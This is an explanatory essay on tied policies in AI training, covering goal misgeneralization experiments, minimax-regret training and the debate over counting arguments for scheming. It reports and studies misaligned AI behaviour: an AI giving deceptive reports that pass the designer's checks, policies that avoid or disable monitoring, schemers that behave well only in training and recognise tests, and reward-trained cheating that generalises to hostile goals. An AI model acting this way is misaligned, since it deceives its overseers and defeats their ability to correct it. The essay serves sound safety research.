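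One reason to design for the worst case is that it is often much easier to reason about than realistic cases, according to a comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. A designer who can show that every tied policy is acceptable doesn't need a theory of how training chooses among them. But almost every answer-only reward fails this test, and a designer can't infer much from that failure about what training will produce.

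A second reason is that some outcomes are bad enough to deserve priority. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* argues for concentrating on measures that make particularly bad outcomes less likely. Here "worst-case" refers to how bad the outcome is, not to an assumption about ties. A designer who averages can address the same concern by giving such outcomes a very low utility, and may then prefer making them slightly less likely to improving ordinary performance by a large amount.

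Third, something may be selecting the worst policy on purpose, which makes equal weights especially misleading. Suppose 1,000 policies tie and one of them disables the designer's monitoring. An agent that picks at random disables it in one run out of 1,000 on average. But an agent that earlier training has left with even a slight preference for avoiding monitoring may pick that policy every time. Adding 9,000 harmless policies to the tie would make the random agent safer without changing what the agent with the preference does.

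Marklund and colleagues support this distinction by contrasting a policy chosen without any information about the environment with one that a highly capable agent chooses to maximise an arbitrary reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe. Their theorems are about misspecified rewards, but the contrast also applies to an agent that chooses among tied policies to pursue a second goal.

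A designer who thinks the agent may be hostile doesn't have to assume that it is. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) model a designer who decides how much patient information to give an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating a patient who doesn't. The AI reports how the new information relates to the need for treatment, and the designer treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need it. An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI tries to do as much harm as possible, but its report has to match what the designer already knows.

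In one example, the designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment. A new attribute divides the patients into a group of 40%, all of whom need treatment, and a group of 60%, none of whom do. The misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This passes the designer's check, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the larger group and gets −0.6 instead of the 0.4 that an aligned AI would have provided. The false report matches the true one on everything the designer can check, much as tied policies earn the same reward.

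Let α be the probability that the AI is misaligned. Giving it this attribute is worth 0.4(1 − α) − 0.6α = 0.4 − α. The designer could instead provide an attribute that singles out just under a fifth of the patients. This limits both the possible gain and the possible harm to about 0.2, so it is worth about 0.2 − 0.4α. Giving the AI no new information is worth 0.

The designer should provide the full attribute if α is below 1/3, the limited one if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing if α is higher. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of the patients in every group need treatment, the middle range disappears, and the best choice switches from the full attribute to nothing at α = 1/2.

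These thresholds are high because a mistaken treatment does only as much harm as a correct one does good. If a mistake did 100 times as much harm, then in a group where few patients need treatment, full trust would be better than none only if α were below 1/101, or about 1%. Limiting what the AI can affect wouldn't change that threshold, because in such a group it reduces the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion. But it would limit the damage if the designer's estimate of α were wrong.

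## What if policies tie in training and differ only in deployment?

Two policies can tie in training even if the reward function is correct in every situation, because they may behave differently only in situations the agent never trained in. Suppose the delivery robot trains at a thousand houses, and at each one the doormat lies at the end of the garden path. Carrying the parcel to the doormat and carrying it to the end of the path earn the same reward. At a house where the path runs past the door to a pond, a robot that goes to the end of the path drops the parcel in the water. The doorstep sensor would register no parcel, so the two policies would earn different rewards at this house, but the robot never trained there.

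To resolve this tie, the designer has to add a house with a pond to training. The reward already measures the right thing, whereas the tie between the garden path and the glass door called for a new measurement.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. One used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so the policies "get the coin" and "go to the end" tied. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

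They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new levels but uses them as if it were pursuing a different reward. (An agent that got stuck or ran into an enemy would show a failure of capability instead.)

Since both policies earned the same reward, something else had to determine which one the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn, either because they depend on simpler features or because they give the agent feedback more often. The result can look arbitrary. In their maze experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not shape, in 89% of 102 trials. A designer might have wanted the agent to seek lines, but nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape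 mattered.

A little variety in training can be enough to break the tie. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins elsewhere too. However, when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

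*CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy. An agent kept learning on the new levels without reward information and came to pursue the coin. This works only if the designer can collect examples of the new situations before mistakes in them cause serious harm.

### Average return and largest regret

If 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, the exact tie becomes a near-tie, because a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 2% of the available reward on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies when training can still produce such a policy despite the gap, and proposes an objective that makes the gap large.

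They call one complete setting of the environment a level. In their main example, a level is a maze with a starting point for a mouse and a position for some cheese. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner, where the cheese usually lies. They classify levels as follows:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
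- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C.

The definition includes "at least one" because policies can also tie on the proxy goal. If walls cut off the corner, every policy is equally bad at reaching it, including those that ignore the cheese.

The regret of policy π in level θ is the gap between the best return available there and the return that π gets:

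G(π, θ) = (maximum over π′ of V(π′, θ)) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected return in that level. Ordinary training aims for the maximum expected value, which is the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The alternative, minimax expected regret, looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

minimise over π: [ maximum over θ of G(π, θ) ]

This is worst-case planning over situations. The pessimistic value of a reward, by contrast, takes the worst policy among those that tie.

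A small calculation shows how much the choice of objective matters. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely training levels, the best return in each is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in only 10 of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 in the other 9,990 levels and 0 in those 10. A clumsy mouse goes to the cheese but wastes a little time, so it earns 0.995 in every level.

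| Policy | Average return in training | Largest regret | Average return if 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes clumsily to the cheese | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.999 | 1 | 0.1 |

The mouse that ignores the cheese has a better average than the clumsy one, but its largest regret is as high as a policy's can be. If the distinguishing levels were even rarer, its average would be closer to 1 but its largest regret would not change.

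### What the theorems establish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this contrast in two theorems. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds a policy that scores within ε of the best possible value on the training objective. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

By the theorem about average return, if α is no larger than ε, some policy that training might accept pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true return by more than βC. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and does badly on the true goal wherever the two conflict. This policy loses no true return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its training average drops by at most α and stays within ε of the best. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

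This shows that training could end with such a policy, but not how likely that is. An exact maximiser would reject the policy if α is above 0, however rare the distinguishing levels are, but may choose it if α is 0.

The theorem about regret guarantees that every policy within ε of the minimax optimum also comes within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever mixture of levels deployment contains. The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in all of them, and the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that optimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of them.

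The same ε is much harder to achieve for regret than for average return. A policy within 0.01 of the best average can fail completely in 1% of levels, while one within 0.01 of the minimax optimum has to do well in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every mixture is within ε of the minimax optimum. So the objective selects exactly the policies that are safe under any change of levels, but the theorem doesn't show whether training can find one.

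The guarantee also requires that training can produce the levels that distinguish the policies, and that the reward is reliable in those levels. The second condition fails for the delivery robot because it earns full reward for breaking the glass door at every house. Its regret is therefore 0 everywhere, and a search for high-regret houses would not reveal the problem.

In practice, a program called the adversary searches for levels with high regret, and it may miss the worst ones. If it finds a level whose regret is within η of the largest, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η, which is a fairly mild loss.

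Minimax regret can create harmful ties of its own when information is hidden from the agent. Suppose a mouse must turn left to reach the cheese in one maze and right in another, but can't tell the two apart. Tossing a coin gives it a regret of 0.5 in each, and no policy has a smaller maximum. In a third maze, which it recognises, it could reach the cheese every time. But any regret up to 0.5 there leaves the maximum unchanged, so a mouse that always gets the cheese in the third maze ties with one that gets it half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest breaking the tie with a further rule that keeps reducing regret in the remaining levels.

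Maximising the worst return instead of minimising the largest regret works poorly because some mazes are unsolvable. Every policy earns 0 in a maze where walls enclose the cheese, so all policies tie on their worst return. When the researchers tried this objective, in most settings about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of mazes generated with the cheese in the corner. The agents learned little and performed poorly even in ordinary mazes. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem because regret is 0 in unsolvable mazes.

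### Regret-based training in small mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three environments, using mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

- In "cheese in the corner", the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner.
- In "cheese on a dish", the cheese usually lies on a dish, so going to the dish is the proxy goal.
- In "keys and chests", the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so gathering keys is nearly always useful. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that gathers every key wastes time.

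The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried shares of 0 and 1. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Their standard method, domain randomisation, draws random levels from a fixed distribution. They compared it with two regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL. PLR stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small random changes to the stored ones.

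Agents trained with domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to generalise correctly in "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests", and about 1% in "cheese on a dish". So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. Agents trained with smaller shares still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing levels.

In "cheese in the corner", all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at a share of 1%, and some did at lower shares. The most capable combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return in each maze, was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, even 1 level in 100,000.

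But a designer usually can't calculate the best possible return. The practical version estimates it as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. This estimate failed in "keys and chests", where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. If a mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and still opens one, the estimated regret is 0 while the true regret is about 2. The adversary then discards the levels that would teach the mouse something. These errors affected ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL can optimise more freely for a wrong estimate.

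The methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because they must encounter one before they can store or copy it. When the share of distinguishing levels was 0, ACCEL succeeded only if the researchers allowed its edits to create them, for example by moving the cheese anywhere in the maze. This requires the designer to let the cheese's position vary. A designer who never imagined a path leading to a pond might not let the editor extend the path. Even some successful agents failed to collect the cheese at certain positions.

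Longer training helped domain randomisation a little. In "cheese on a dish", when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, it gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower percentages, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long for the same number of training steps because they also have to evaluate levels.

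Another experiment shows how much the outcome of the near-tie depended on the agent's input, which is a stack of grids. In the main experiments, six grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. When one grid marked each, every method became fairly robust, even with very few distinguishing levels. The reward and the mazes were the same, so the extra copies of the dish had made domain randomisation more likely to produce the proxy policy. The regret-based methods were much more robust to the extra copies.

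### A policy that behaves well only while it is being trained

Situations that distinguish tied policies are harder to find if the agent can tell when it is in training. A policy that does whatever earns reward during training and pursues another goal afterwards ties with a well-behaved policy in every training situation, and only a real opportunity to misbehave would separate them. A designer can stage such opportunities, but a policy that recognises the staging behaves well and still earns full reward. The adversary in minimax regret doesn't help if it can't imitate real opportunities convincingly.

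In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. The central argument is that performing well in training may be a good strategy for gaining power, since it helps the model reach deployment with its goals intact. If so, very many goals would motivate good performance, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.

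Carlsmith develops this into two versions of a counting argument. The strict version is that more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. The weaker, "hazy" version is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training works against it. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version but admits it is "not especially principled".

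Training may well discourage scheming. A schemer has to reason about its long-term plans and look for chances to act on them, which could reduce its reward. Before a model understands that it is in training, goals that could later motivate scheming also reduce its reward whenever they conflict with the task. And if a model cooperates to protect its goals, training may change them anyway. If scheming reduces reward, the policies are not exactly tied, but the difference affects the outcome only if training can detect it.

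Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that scheming would explain much of a model's good performance. The estimate applies to a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human level, that understands its situation and is trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. Developers might reduce the risk by training on shorter tasks or by searching harder for bad behaviour before the model understands that it is in training.

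### Does it matter how many such policies there are?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems is

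19,999^99,999,008

Only 1 in 19,999 of these functions gives the right answer to any particular new problem, and almost none get even half of the new problems right, yet trained networks do learn to add.

Ordinary training can avoid bad solutions even when many of them lie close to the one it finds. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but did no better than chance on new data. Many of these networks lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which was 98.5% accurate.

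Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. They also argue that networks learn context-dependent habits, and that a "goal" is mostly a way of describing the behaviour these habits produce. On this view, it makes no sense to imagine training as drawing a goal from a large list. They also say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in training. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

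Their addition example is strong evidence against weighting all functions equally, but weaker evidence about deployment, because the new problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The CoinRun agent also handled new levels of the familiar kind, but it ran past the coin when the coin was moved. Although Belrose and Pope cite research in which good training performance predicted good test performance even on fairly different data, this is an average tendency, and CoinRun is an exception.

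Some commenters on the essay defended a weighted count of policies. They argued that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones do, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalise. Others objected that the prediction then comes from the weighting, and the number of policies adds little.

A calculation supports that objection. Suppose 1,000 policies tie in training and only one is the intended policy. With equal weights, its probability is 0.1%. Suppose instead that each policy has a weight of 2^(−k), where k is the number of bits needed to describe it. If the intended policy needs 10 bits and each of the others needs 25, the intended policy has a probability of about 97%. But if one of the others needs only 8 bits, that probability falls to about 20%. In this example, a single simple proxy, such as "move right", lowers the intended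 policy's probability more than hundreds of complicated ones do.

Commenters disagreed about which case scheming resembles. One view is that a schemer's goal can be as simple as you like, because any goal will motivate good behaviour in training. The opposing view is that the planning and pretence needed to act on that goal make the whole policy complicated. One reply was that a very capable model will have learned to plan anyway, so scheming may add little complexity.

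The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line drawn across a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we choose the line's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint at random. A count of possible goals also depends on how we describe them, as the delivery robot's average depended on how its designer listed the routes.

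In the discussion below the post, its author grants that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works. As an analogy, the author suggests that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs because it selected for them. A critic answers that under almost any natural way of describing the space, goals that are good for humans are very rare unless somebody builds in specific information about them. Training data may contain such information, so the disagreement then depends on how training uses it.

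### What the disagreement means for a designer

The estimates of 25% and 0.1% can lead to opposite decisions. With payoffs like the delivery robot's, a designer who averages can tolerate a disaster whose probability is at most roughly three divided by the size of the loss. If scheming would cause a loss of 1,000, that limit is about 0.3%, so the designer would choose a safer, more restricted design under Carlsmith's estimate but not under Belrose and Pope's.

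If scheming would cause a loss of a million, both estimates are far above the limit, so even a designer who rejects the counting argument would choose the restricted design.

### How training might select a motive

More recent work asks which motives training would reinforce. The forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* considers patterns of thought that lead a model to behave in ways that earn reward, and so help the same patterns survive into deployment. It describes three kinds:

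- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake.
- Schemers want influence in deployment as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that happen to work well on the training tasks, such as flattering the user or writing code that handles only the known tests.

If training has a single best behaviour, an optimal reward-seeker, kludge and schemer all produce it, so the reward can't separate them. They would act differently in deployment. A capable reward-seeker might pursue new and drastic ways to get reward when they became available. A kludge probably wouldn't pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently, and a schemer might try to disable oversight. The post therefore warns against treating all cheating by current models as the same problem.

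This account explains why the candidates tie but doesn't predict which one wins. The post also acknowledges that it leaves out how models might change their own motives by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that earlier training strongly influences which of the tied policies a model learns. In this account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from the text it reads, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. What the Assistant does in a new situation then depends on what sort of character would have behaved as it did in training. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives, although a model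 can understand a concept without caring about it.

If this is right, counting all possible goals is a poor guide, because training starts from characters that already exist in human writing. This is only partly reassuring, because human writing includes many deceivers and some hostile machines. A designer would want to know both how much reward a behaviour earns and which characters fit it.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes an experiment that gives some support to this idea. Rewarding a model for cheating had led it to express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, it didn't express this desire. Anthropic's explanation is that cheating on request doesn't suggest a malicious character, much as a child who plays a bully in a school play doesn't learn to be one. Training encouraged cheating in both cases, but the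 models generalised from it differently.

The result shows that rewarded behaviour alone doesn't determine what a model does elsewhere. It doesn't show that either model was scheming, and their training inputs differed because only one received the request. The explanation in terms of character is Anthropic's interpretation of its own model, and other mechanisms might produce the same pattern.

Behavioural tests have a similar limitation. *From personas to intentions*, a forum post on studying what motivates models, warns that training could improve a model's scores on alignment tests without changing its motives. A good score rules out policies that misbehave in the tested situations, but a schemer that recognises the test would score the same as an honest model.
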